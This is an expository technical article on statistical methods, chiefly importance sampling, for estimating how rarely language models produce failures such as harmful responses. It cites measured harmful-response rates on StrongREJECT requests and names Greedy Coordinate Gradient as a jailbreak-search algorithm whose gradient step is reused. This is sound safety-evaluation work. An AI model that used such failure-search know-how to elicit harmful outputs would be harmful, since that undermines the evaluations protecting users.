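# Importance sampling and splitting for estimating a language model's rare failure rate

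## The failure rate and what must be known about the inputs

A language model's failure rate is the probability that it fails on an input drawn from a stated input distribution. Depending on the evaluation, a failure might be a response with working instructions for a bomb, or a command that deletes a company's database while the model is running as an autonomous agent. Evaluators usually measure the failure rate by running the model many times and counting failures. But if the rate is one in a million, a test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of finding no failures, so it usually can't distinguish that rate from one in a billion.

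Rare-event simulation, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, has long been used in engineering and finance. Researchers have recently applied two of its families of methods to language models. Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution, under which failures are common, and reweights the results. Splitting copies the samples that have come closest to failure and continues from the copies. Both can give an estimate with far fewer model calls than counting failures takes, but the evaluator must know more about the inputs, or about how the text is generated, than counting requires.

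### Tokens, logits and decoding

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a number, the logit, from the text so far. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities for the next token:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The operator chooses the temperature T. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the token with the highest logit, and at temperature 0 that token gets all of the probability. Decoding at temperature 0 is called greedy decoding or argmax sampling, and it is deterministic, so the same prompt always yields the same response. Random decoding draws the next token from the probabilities, so it can yield different responses to the same prompt.

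Generation is autoregressive, which means that the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Such products shrink quickly. An ordinary response of 200 tokens can have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, if each token has probability one half. Since every long response is improbable, a failure is rare only if the total probability of all the responses that exhibit it is small. Nobody can compute that total directly, because there are too many possible responses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens.

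### One rate, two sources of rarity

Write p(x) for the probability of the prompt x under the input distribution, and r(x) for the chance that the model fails when it receives x. The failure rate μ is

μ = Σₓ p(x) r(x)

where the sum runs over every possible prompt. The chance r(x) is itself a sum, over all responses that the judge counts as failures, of p(y | x). (The judge is the program, model or person that classifies outputs. If the judge makes mistakes, μ is the rate of flagged outputs instead of the rate of real failures.) Under greedy decoding r(x) is either 0 or 1, and μ is simply the total probability of the prompts that trigger the failure.

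Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the problem in this greedy form, with an input distribution, a model, and a yes-or-no property of the output. The property can be as broad as whether code contains bugs, which they would formalize by asking a second model that question and checking whether its answer ends in "YES".

Two models can both have a failure rate of one in a million but fail in very different ways. One might fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while the other has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt. Most users of the first model are safe, but someone who finds the bad prompt can repeat the failure at will. The second model has no such prompt, but anyone who queries it enough times will see a failure.

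In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the failures are rare only because the inputs that cause them are rare. They fed random prompts to transformers of one, two and four layers at temperature 0, and estimated how often the model would output a particular token. They picked target tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts. They study such small probabilities partly because the input distribution can shift after training, especially when an adversary chooses the prompts. A failure that depends on rare inputs can then become common without any change in the model.

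In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study rare outputs to unaltered prompts. They gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request at temperature 1, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These results depend heavily on the fine-tuned model that judged the responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would put about 63% of requests in the "at least one" group. Still, greedy decoding produces only one response per prompt, so it cannot measure how much probability the other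 responses have.

Real deployments mix the two sources. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no adversarial intent, can change its chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. So r(x) can vary widely even among prompts that a reader would call the same question, and an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to r(x) for similar prompts. Yang and colleagues fix the prompt to isolate the search for rare outputs, and note that the risk in deployment may be an average over inputs. They estimate r(x) for a single x, and a failure rate in the full sense also requires the weights p(x).

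### Plain sampling and what it costs

In plain sampling, also called naive or crude Monte Carlo, the evaluator draws n prompts independently from the input distribution, runs the model once on each, and divides the number of failures by n. Each run fails with probability μ, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly μ. This holds for every n, including n = 1, where the estimate is always 0 or 1. Unbiasedness alone therefore guarantees very little about any single estimate.

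The scatter is what matters for a single experiment. The variance of the estimate is μ(1 − μ)/n. Its square root is the standard deviation, and dividing that by μ gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − μ) / (nμ)) ≈ 1 / √(nμ)

The product nμ is the expected number of failures in the experiment, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. The relative error for one draw is √((1 − μ)/μ), which grows without limit as the event gets rarer. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that when the event is rare, the most likely estimate is zero unless n is huge.

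Solving for n gives a sample size of about 1/(μδ²) for a target relative error δ, the formula in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015). If μ is one in a million and δ is 10%, n is 100 million. That many samples yield 100 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2 in a million. Looser targets need fewer samples. For a rate of one in 100,000, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest using on the order of a million samples, which means ten expected failures and a relative error of about 32%.

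Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods 65,536 model calls. At a true failure rate of one in a million, plain sampling with that budget returns an estimate of zero in about 94% of experiments. In the other 6%, it finds at least one failure and gives an estimate at least 15 times the true rate. Across all experiments, the estimates average to the true rate, but none is close to it. Wu and Hilton also remark that a zero estimate cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

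The reference values for the tests came from running 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, for every combination of model and input distribution, which was feasible because the models were tiny. An event with a probability of one in a billion, at the rare end of the tested range, still turns up only about four times in such a run, so its reference value has a relative error of nearly 50%.

Plain sampling can bound the failure rate even when it finds no failures. If the rate is μ, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for μ gives an upper 95% confidence bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples larger than 30, crediting the statistician Hanley. In the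 reports of keyhole surgery it reviewed, no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Because the samples were small, the upper bounds still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the report.

By this rule, three million runs without a failure support the claim that a language model's failure rate is below one in a million. That is far fewer than the 100 million runs needed for a 10% estimate, but a run of three million without a failure is likely only if the true rate is well below the claimed limit. If the true rate is half of one in a million, it happens only 22% of the time. The runs must also be independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. For example, ten thousand responses to one request without a failure bound the failure rate for that request at 3 in 10,000, but they give no bound for other requests.

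Rates this small matter because language models receive so many messages. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If one in a million led to a failure, there would be more than 2,500 failures a day. The number of messages is probably larger now, because ChatGPT had over 500 million users at the time of that report and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. At 2.5 billion messages a day, users send 100 million messages, the size of the evaluator's whole sample, in about an hour.

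| Failure rate | Runs per expected failure | Failure-free runs for a 95% bound at this rate | Runs for 10% relative error | Expected failures a day at 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 2.5 |

So far the source of the rarity has made no difference. With one response per prompt, the cost of plain sampling depends on μ alone. It does make a difference once the evaluator economizes on prompts, as benchmarks do, and draws k responses to each of m prompts. The variance of the estimate is then

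( Var[r(x)] + E[r(x)(1 − r(x))] / k ) / m

where the variance and the mean E run over prompts drawn from the input distribution. If one prompt in a million always fails, r(x) is 0 or 1, the second term vanishes, and extra responses add cost and no information. If every prompt fails once in a million tries, the first term vanishes, and 1,000 responses to each of 100,000 prompts are worth as much as single responses to 100 million prompts. A benchmark of a few hundred prompts, however often one repeats it, can measure failures of the second kind and will almost certainly miss the first.

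### What the evaluator knows about the inputs

Plain sampling needs only prompts drawn with the right frequencies, so it never uses the value of p(x). Importance sampling over prompts needs that value because it weights each sample by p(x), the prompt's original probability, divided by its probability under the altered distribution. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, count this need for exact input probabilities among the method's drawbacks.

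Text is discrete, but every distribution over it still has a density in the relevant sense, a probability mass function that assigns a probability to each exact string. Wu and Hilton's weights are ratios of two such functions. The difficulty is that often nobody can evaluate these functions. There is some probability that the next message to a chatbot will be a particular 40-word question about tax law, but no formula for it. The same can happen with a fully artificial source. Suppose that a language model first writes a private plan for a test prompt and then the prompt itself. The probability of the prompt is a sum over all the plans that could have led to it, and there are too many to add up, even though the probability of each step is known.

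What an evaluator can do therefore depends on the kind of access to the input distribution, and four cases cover most of the ground.

In the most favorable case, the evaluator can compute the probability of any prompt. Wu and Hilton built eight such input distributions by drawing each token independently of the others, so the probability of a prompt is a product of numbers from a table. One distribution consists of 33 tokens of hexadecimal characters, another of 26 tokens drawn by their frequency in English text. These prompts are unrealistic, since tokens drawn independently do not form English sentences even when their frequencies match English. Wu and Hilton list this as a limitation and suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution. An openly available language model that writes prompts directly, without a private plan, would keep the probabilities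 computable, because the product formula for responses also applies to the prompts it writes. Filtering out unsuitable prompts afterwards causes little difficulty, because it multiplies the probabilities of the surviving prompts by one common factor, which the evaluator can estimate from the share that survives.

A single fixed prompt, which Angell, Yang and their colleagues study, is the extreme case in which one prompt has probability 1. There are then no input probabilities to determine. The only randomness is in the responses, and the model under test supplies their probabilities.

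Some generators don't report probabilities but let the evaluator run them and rerun parts of the process. A commercial language model may accept half a prompt and return a random continuation without reporting how likely it was. A program that fills in a template (first a profession, then a task, then a tone of voice) allows something similar, since the evaluator can redraw the task and keep the rest. Liu and colleagues use this kind of access, although they apply it to responses rather than prompts. Their method pauses generation at set points, copies some of the partial responses, drops others, and lets the original model continue. It computes the weights by keeping track of the copies, so it never needs the probability of a token sequence, and the estimate is still unbiased.

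The evaluator has less access when a generator can only run from the start, such as a contractor's service that returns one finished test conversation per request and reveals nothing about how it was made. The evaluator can still draw as many independent prompts as the budget allows, so plain sampling and the 3/n bound work as before. But the evaluator can't calculate weights without the prompts' probabilities, and can't continue a promising prompt from a halfway point. Sometimes the contractor can ease these limits by letting the evaluator set the generator's random numbers. The evaluator can then replay a run with some of them changed, which amounts to a partial rerun.

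Developers who care about real use often have only a log of past prompts. OpenAI's published accounts of ChatGPT use are based on such logs. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) bases part of its analysis on a 0.1% sample of users with accounts from a certain period, and uses a classifier to sort their messages into 53 categories. Nobody can draw new prompts from the period a log covers, and the next period will be different. For example, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages about images and other media has risen to 7.8% since OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, and that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in almost every country it covers.

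An evaluator can always treat the log as the input distribution, with equal probability for each entry. Every p(x) is then known exactly, as in the most favorable case, but the estimate applies only to the log. A kind of prompt that makes up one in ten million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a log of a million. If the failures come from such prompts and none are in the log, no amount of computation on the log will find them. It can still find rare responses to the prompts that are in the log.

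## Importance sampling: the estimator, its conditions and its variance

Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution called the proposal. Suppose a failing response has a probability of one in ten million under the model and one in a hundred under the proposal. The proposal produces it 100,000 times as often as the model does, so each occurrence should count as 1/100,000 of a failure, a fraction called the response's importance weight.

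The same algebra covers random prompts and random responses. Write s for whatever the evaluator draws, which can be a prompt, a response to a fixed prompt, or a prompt together with its response. Let p(s) be its original probability, q(s) its probability under the proposal, and f(s) a function that is 1 if the judge counts s as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate μ is the sum of p(s) f(s) over all s. The evaluator draws s₁, …, sₙ independently from q, computes the weights w(s) = p(s)/q(s), and reports

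μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(sᵢ) f(sᵢ)

### Why the estimate is unbiased

The expected value of one term is a sum over the samples that the proposal can produce:

E[w(s) f(s)] = Σ q(s) · (p(s)/q(s)) · f(s) = Σ p(s) f(s), over all s with q(s) > 0

The proposal's probabilities cancel, and the last sum equals μ as long as it leaves out no failing sample that the original distribution can produce. This gives the support condition, which Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, state for importance sampling in general:

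q(s) > 0 whenever p(s) f(s) > 0

The proposal can give zero probability to samples that pass without biasing the estimator. If it also gives zero probability to some failures, the estimator's expected value is μ minus the probability of those failures under the original distribution. More samples don't reduce this downward bias.

A proposal for a language model can easily break the condition. A proposal that starts every response with "Sure, here is" never produces a harmful response that starts differently. One that draws each token from the 50 most likely excludes every response containing a less likely token, although the original model may draw from the whole vocabulary. An evaluator who doesn't know where the failures are can keep q(s) positive wherever p(s) is positive, a choice that Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls a safe harbor.

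### The proposal with zero variance

One proposal removes the scatter entirely:

q\*(s) = p(s) f(s) / μ

The distribution q\* is the original distribution restricted to failures and rescaled to sum to one. Every draw from it fails and every weight equals μ, so a single sample gives μ exactly. But computing the weight requires μ, and as Rubino and Tuffin remark, someone who knows μ doesn't need to simulate. The evaluator could draw from q\* without knowing μ by running the original model and keeping only the failures. That takes 1/μ runs per failure on average, the same as plain sampling, and the weights are still unknown.

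For processes that unfold in steps, Tuffin (2015), in *Rare event simulation applied to dependability analysis*, gives the zero-variance proposal one step at a time. Applied to text, let g(t) be the probability that a partial text t ends in failure if the original model completes it. The ideal proposal then picks the next token u with probability

q\*(u | t) = p(u | t) · g(tu) / g(t)

where tu is the text with u appended. Each token becomes more or less likely by the factor by which it changes the chance of failure. For the empty text g is μ itself, and for every other partial text it is another unknown of the same kind.

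A rough approximation of g can be enough. Tuffin estimated the chance that two nodes of a communication network lose contact when each of its 30 links fails with a probability of one in a thousand. He replaced g with the probability of the most likely set of broken links that would separate the nodes. The true answer is about two in a billion, and a single draw had a relative error of 5.7%, compared with about 2.2 million percent under plain sampling. The computation took 16 times as long. Engineers can find the most likely separating set from the network diagram, but there is no such diagram for a language model's failures.

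### Scarcity and dispersion

Practical proposals fall short of q\* because some of their draws pass and because their failures occur in the wrong proportions. Yang and colleagues split the variance into these two parts. Let h be the hit rate, the probability that a draw from the proposal fails, and let q_F(s) = q(s)/h be the proposal's distribution among failures. The weight of a failing sample is then

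w(s) = (μ/h) · q\*(s)/q_F(s)

so failing samples have an average weight of μ/h. The chi-square divergence measures how far the proportions are off:

χ² = average of (q\*(s)/q_F(s) − 1)² over s drawn from q_F

It is zero if all failing samples have equal weights. The average of w² f works out to (μ²/h)(1 + χ²). Subtracting μ² and dividing by n gives

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/n) · [ (1 − h)/h + χ²/h ]

Yang and colleagues call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. The squared relative error is the bracket divided by n, so for a given h and χ² it doesn't depend on how rare the failure is. If 30% of proposals fail and their weights are equal, the bracket is 2.33, and a relative error of 10% takes about 233 samples. With the same failure rate but a χ² of 9, it takes about 3,230 samples. χ² is about 9, for example, when one kind of failure makes up half of the original failures but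 only about 2.6% of the proposal's.

| Hit rate h | χ² among failures | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (plain sampling) | 0 | 100 million |
| 3% | 0 | 3,230 |
| 30% | 0 | 233 |
| 30% | 9 | 3,230 |
| 100% | 9 | 900 |

A proposal that fails 3% of the time in the right proportions is therefore as good as one that fails 30% of the time with a divergence of 9. Once failures are reasonably common, making them more common helps little, and it can make the estimator worse if it distorts the proportions.

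An example from Rubino and Tuffin shows this effect. A component with an exponentially distributed lifetime has about a 9.5% chance of breaking before a deadline, and the proposal raises its breakdown rate. By their formula, a 20-fold increase makes 86% of draws fail and cuts the variance to about 6% of plain sampling's. A 70-fold increase makes 99.9% of draws fail, but the variance is twice that of plain sampling. The 70-fold increase concentrates breakdowns early in the period, while the original distribution spreads them almost evenly. A breakdown just before the deadline is therefore very unlikely under the proposal, so its weight is about 150 times the average for failures.

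### Effective sample size

Evaluators usually summarize the inequality of the weights by the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. Owen derives the formula by treating the weights as fixed numbers attached to independent observations, and warns that in importance sampling the weight and the outcome depend on the same draw. The formula only approximates a ratio of variances. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that this ratio depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same weighted samples can work well for one quantity and very badly for another.

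For a failure rate, the relevant weights are those of the failing samples, because the others contribute nothing to the estimate. Write n_F for the effective sample size computed from failing samples only. With many samples it approaches nh/(1 + χ²), and the variance formula becomes

relative error² ≈ 1/n_F − 1/n

The 3,230 samples in the example contain about 970 failures. These give about as much precision as 97 equally weighted failures, close to the 100 that plain sampling needs.

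### Longer texts, wilder weights

When the evaluator samples responses, the weight is a product of one ratio per token, the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Small differences between the two models therefore compound. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two probabilities typically differ by about 10%. The variances add, so over 500 tokens the logarithm of the weight is approximately normal with a variance of 500 × 0.01 = 5. The mean of the squared weight divided by the square of the mean weight is then about e⁵, or 148, so n sampled responses have an effective sample size of about n/148.

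The loss grows exponentially with length. At 100 tokens it is a factor of 2.7, and at 1,000 tokens a factor of 22,000. Keeping the loss to a factor of 150 over a 5,000-token response would require the models to differ by only about 3% per token. Real log-ratios are rarely independent, and the loss is greater if they tend to deviate in the same direction.

A factor shared by the weights of all failing responses cancels from n_F, so only the variation around it matters. If the log-weights of failing responses have a variance of 5 and 30% of proposals fail, a 10% relative error requires about 49,000 samples, compared with 233 if the weights were equal. Plain sampling would need 100 million for a failure rate of one in a million.

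A proposal therefore works better when it changes only what affects the failure. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random duration takes more than 70 days, which happened in 2 of 10,000 plain simulations. His first proposal made all ten tasks four times as long on average. The effective sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000, and one simulation had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was about 1/1,200 of plain sampling's. A proposal that changes a language model's style throughout a response, when only a few tokens determine whether it fails, resembles Owen's first proposal.

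### How many samples are enough

Variance can overstate the number of samples needed, because extremely rare and extremely large weights may dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure the typical error instead. Their result for rare events uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the ideal one:

D = average of log(q\*(s)/q(s)) over s drawn from q\*

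About e^D samples are necessary and sufficient for μ̂/μ to be close to 1, provided that log(q\*(s)/q(s)) varies little across failures drawn from the original distribution. For plain sampling, q\*(s)/q(s) is 1/μ at every failure, so e^D is 1/μ.

D is also the sum of a scarcity term, log(1/h), and a dispersion term, the divergence D_F between q\* and q_F, so the required sample size is about e^(D_F)/h. The corresponding factor in the variance formula is (1 + χ²)/h, which is never smaller and can be far larger. In the 500-token example, e^(D_F) is about 12 and 1 + χ² is 148. The log weights vary so much in that example that 12/h gives the required sample size only to within a factor of about nine.

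*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that such bounds also limit how far the proposal may be from its target when the sample budget is fixed. Wu and Hilton allowed each method 65,536 model calls, or about e¹¹, so D must stay below roughly 11.

With far fewer than e^D samples, the estimate is usually too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove an upper bound on the probability that it reaches any given fraction of the true rate, and this bound shrinks as the sample size falls further below e^D. The estimator is still unbiased because a few runs give estimates that are far too high.

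In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition for problems in which failures become rarer or the problem grows larger. The ratio μ̂/μ converges to 1 if and only if q\*(s)/q(s), for a failure s drawn from the original distribution, becomes negligible compared with n. The condition therefore depends on the weight at failures typical of the original model, which may differ from those typical of the proposal. They also prove that the estimate can fail to converge even when the expected number of observed failures grows without limit.

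Their condition doesn't require a finite variance. In a standard test case, the rare event is a Gaussian variable landing beyond a distant plane. The best-fitting Gaussian proposal then gives an estimator with infinite variance, yet the number of samples it needs to converge doesn't grow as the event gets rarer. For texts of limited length, the variance is finite because there are finitely many such texts, but it can still be far too large to estimate from the samples.

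### A region that the proposal misses

Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, with probabilities 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁷, so its failure rate is one in a million. The evaluator finds a proposal that produces the first kind with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 10⁻⁹, and draws 1,000 samples from it. If the weights are equal within each kind, they are 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the first and 800 for the second.

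In nearly every run, about 500 samples are failures of the first kind and none are of the second, so the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the true rate. The diagnostics still look normal. The failing samples all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is about 500, and the relative error computed from the data is about 3%.

About one run in a million contains a failure of the second kind. Its weight of 800, divided by 1,000 samples, gives an estimate of 0.8, or 800,000 times the true rate. Averaged over all runs, the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ × 0.8 = 10⁻⁶, as unbiasedness requires. Although the support condition holds, an evaluator who makes one run will almost certainly report a fifth of the true rate.

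The true χ² in this example is about 320 million, and a 10% relative error would take about 64 billion samples, far more than plain sampling needs. The condition of Beh and colleagues also correctly requires a very large sample, since q\*/q is 800 million for 80% of the original failures and n must be well above that. The rule of e^D samples gives only about 11 million, which would leave a 99% chance of missing the second kind of failure. The rule fails here because the log-ratio takes two widely separated values.

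But an evaluator cannot calculate any of these numbers without knowing that the second kind of failure exists. Yang and colleagues point out that unobserved kinds of failure can make the divergence arbitrarily large while the effective sample size computed from the data stays high. Any other statistic computed from the same samples would miss the problem too, because a run that never reaches the second kind looks just like a run on a model that has only the first.

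Methods that search for a proposal automatically can miss some of the regions where the event occurs. The cross-entropy method, for example, repeatedly refits the proposal to the most extreme samples so far. Owen used it to estimate the probability that the larger of two standard normal variables exceeds 6. Either variable can cause the event, so there are two equally likely regions. Over ten rounds of 1,000 samples, the proposal moved toward one of them, and the estimate was about half the true value.

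### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposes a safeguard against extreme weights. The evaluator draws a fraction λ of the samples from the original distribution and the rest from the chosen proposal q₀, so that the overall proposal is

q(s) = λ p(s) + (1 − λ) q₀(s)

Since q(s) is at least λ p(s), no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the support condition holds. For a rare failure, the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of plain sampling with the same n. Hesterberg generally uses values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with smaller values for small probabilities. If q₀ is already good, mixing in p adds little error. In his test on a tail probability of 1%, a λ of 0.1 raised the mean squared error by about 10%.

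For text, the evaluator should choose between p and q₀ once per response. Mixing them at every token bounds each token's ratio by 1/λ, but the product of 500 such ratios can be as large as 10⁵⁰⁰ when λ is 0.1. The weight's denominator must be the response's probability under the whole mixture, so both models have to score every response.

A defensive mixture limits the variance caused by a region the proposal misses, but it still rarely samples that region. With λ = 0.1 in the example of two kinds of failure, the weight of the second kind drops from 800 to about 10, and the number of samples needed for a 10% relative error falls from 64 billion to about 800 million. But the second kind still turns up only about once in 12 million draws, because the defensive part is just plain sampling with a tenth of the draws. Nearly every run of 1,000 samples therefore still gives an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

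### Self-normalized weights

Sometimes the evaluator knows p(s) or q(s) only up to a constant factor, for example when a filter has removed an unknown share of the prompts. The factor cancels if the evaluator divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

μ̃ = Σ wᵢ f(sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

This self-normalized estimator is consistent (it converges to μ as n grows) but biased, and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Its support condition is also stricter. The proposal must be able to produce every sample that the original distribution can, including those that pass, because the denominator has to represent the whole distribution.

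That makes it a poor fit for rare failures. A proposal that almost always fails leaves few passing samples for estimating the denominator, and if every sample fails, the estimate is 1. *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2020) gives a lower bound on the estimator's variance for large n. For a rare event, this bound implies a relative error of at least about 2/√n. Even the best proposal, under which half of the samples fail, therefore needs about 400 samples for a 10% relative error.

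In Hesterberg's test with 40 draws, the ordinary estimator had a mean squared error about 1/36 of plain sampling's. The self-normalized estimator, with the same proposal, had an error about 1.7 times plain sampling's. Using a defensive mixture, in which 10% of the proposal is the original distribution, reduced the self-normalized estimator's error to about a tenth of plain sampling's. Hesterberg recommends the ordinary estimator for small probabilities, and an evaluator who can compute an output's exact probability under both the model and the proposal has little reason to use the self-normalized one.

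### Proposals fitted to earlier samples

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that q is fixed before the samples are drawn. In practice the evaluator usually tunes q on samples, and the proof no longer applies if the same samples are reused for the estimate. Suppose someone tries ten proposals, keeps the one whose weighted samples vary least, and reports the estimate from those samples. This selection favors proposals whose samples happened to miss the largest weights, so the estimate tends to be too low.

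The simplest remedy is to freeze the proposal q after tuning and draw fresh samples for the final estimate, as Yang and colleagues do. Given any tuning data, q is then a fixed proposal and the expected estimate is μ, so the expected estimate is also μ when averaged over the tuning data. This requires the support condition to hold for every proposal that the tuning could have produced.

Discarding the tuning samples is wasteful if the tuning takes many rounds, and Owen and Zhou show how to keep them. In round k the evaluator draws from a proposal that depends only on earlier rounds, and computes an estimate μ̂ₖ with that round's own importance weights. Whatever the earlier data, the conditional expected value of μ̂ₖ is μ, so the estimates are unbiased and uncorrelated across rounds. Any weighted average of them is also unbiased if the evaluator fixes the averaging weights in advance. Owen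 and Zhou recommend making these weights proportional to √k, which favors the later and presumably better proposals. If the variance of μ̂ₖ is proportional to k⁻ʸ for some y between 0 and 1, the combined estimate has at most 12.5% more variance than it would with the best possible averaging weights.

Weighting each round by the inverse of its estimated variance brings back the bias. A round that misses the large importance weights has both a low estimate and a low estimated variance, so it gets too much influence. In the extreme case, a round without any failures has an estimate and an estimated variance of zero, and the formula would give it infinite weight.

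## Importance sampling over prompts

When the evaluator can compute the probability of any prompt, importance sampling over prompts needs only a proposal that samples failing prompts often and roughly in proportion to their original probabilities. Wu and Hilton built two such proposals for their small transformers. In their study, the model fails when it gives the highest logit to a chosen target token. These failures are harmless because the target is an arbitrary word or piece of a word.

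### The test problems

The eight input distributions have prompts of 21 to 34 tokens. Besides the hexadecimal and English prompts, they include Spanish prompts, three kinds made from Python code, a quotation screamed in capital letters, and a word list of the form "A for American R for Return". Wu and Hilton picked 256 sufficiently rare target tokens for each distribution and model size, or all such tokens if there were fewer, which gave them nearly 6,000 probabilities to estimate. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only after the methods were final. The results were similar on both halves.

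### Reweighting each position

Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives both algorithms step by step. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. If pᵢ(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, the proposal uses

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/τ)

The score sᵢ(v) estimates how much placing token v at position i raises the target's logit. The constant τ, which is separate from the decoding temperature, sets the strength of the change. A small τ shifts the distribution strongly toward high-scoring tokens, while a large τ leaves it almost unchanged.

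The scores come from gradients. One backward pass through the model gives, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, a linear prediction of how the target's logit would change if that token stood there. The method averages these predictions over prompts drawn from the proposal. Since the proposal itself depends on the scores, the program refines the two together:

1. Set all scores to zero, so that the proposal equals the original distribution.
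2. Draw 256 prompts from the current proposal and run the model forward and backward on each.
3. Compute an importance sampling estimate from these prompts, with the product of pᵢ/qᵢ over all positions as the weight.
4. Update the scores with the new gradients, discounting older batches by a factor of 0.9 per round.
5. After 256 rounds, report the average of the 256 estimates.

This estimate is exactly unbiased, even though the proposal changes between rounds. Each round's proposal depends only on earlier rounds, and the averaging weights are fixed in advance, as Owen and Zhou's argument requires. The exponential is never zero, so the support condition also holds. But weighting all rounds equally gives the poor early proposals as much influence as the later ones.

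### A random walk through prompts

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the prompt as a whole. With M(x) for the target's logit on prompt x, its proposal is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(M(x)/τ) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible prompt, so nobody can compute it, and there is no direct way to draw from q. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm gets around this with a random walk whose long-run distribution is q. At each step the program does the following:

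1. It picks a random position i in the current prompt x and computes the gradient g of the target's logit there.
2. It draws a replacement token v with probability proportional to pᵢ(v) · exp(g(v)/τ), which gives a candidate prompt x′.
3. It moves to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r exceeds 1, and otherwise stays at x, where

r = q(x′) φ(x | x′) / ( q(x) φ(x′ | x) )

Here φ(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ from x. Z cancels because it appears in both q(x′) and q(x). Wu took the gradient-guided replacement from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks. If each token added a fixed amount to the target's logit, r would always be 1. Rejections correct for the error of the linear prediction.

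Wu ran 32 walks in parallel for 3,072 steps each and discarded the first 1,024 steps of each walk as burn-in, when a walk still depends heavily on its starting point. The 98,304 total steps yielded 65,536 samples, so this method exceeded the nominal budget by half. In a 33-token prompt, a walk has about 90 chances to change each token.

### What the unknown constant does to the estimate

The weight of a sample from the walk is p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M(x)/τ), so the evaluator needs Z after all. Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same samples, because exp(−M(x)/τ) averages to 1/Z under q. Inserting that estimate gives

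μ̃ = Σⱼ exp(−M(xⱼ)/τ) f(xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(−M(xⱼ)/τ)

This is the self-normalized estimator, so it is biased even when the samples come from exactly q. (The last line of the published pseudocode has the weight upside down, as q/p, but the formula in the text is correct.)

The finite walk adds another bias because each walk starts from an ordinary prompt and approaches q only gradually. Longer walks reduce both biases, but running more walks of the same length reduces only the one from self-normalization. Successive prompts in a walk differ by at most one token, so 65,536 of them carry much less information than 65,536 independent draws.

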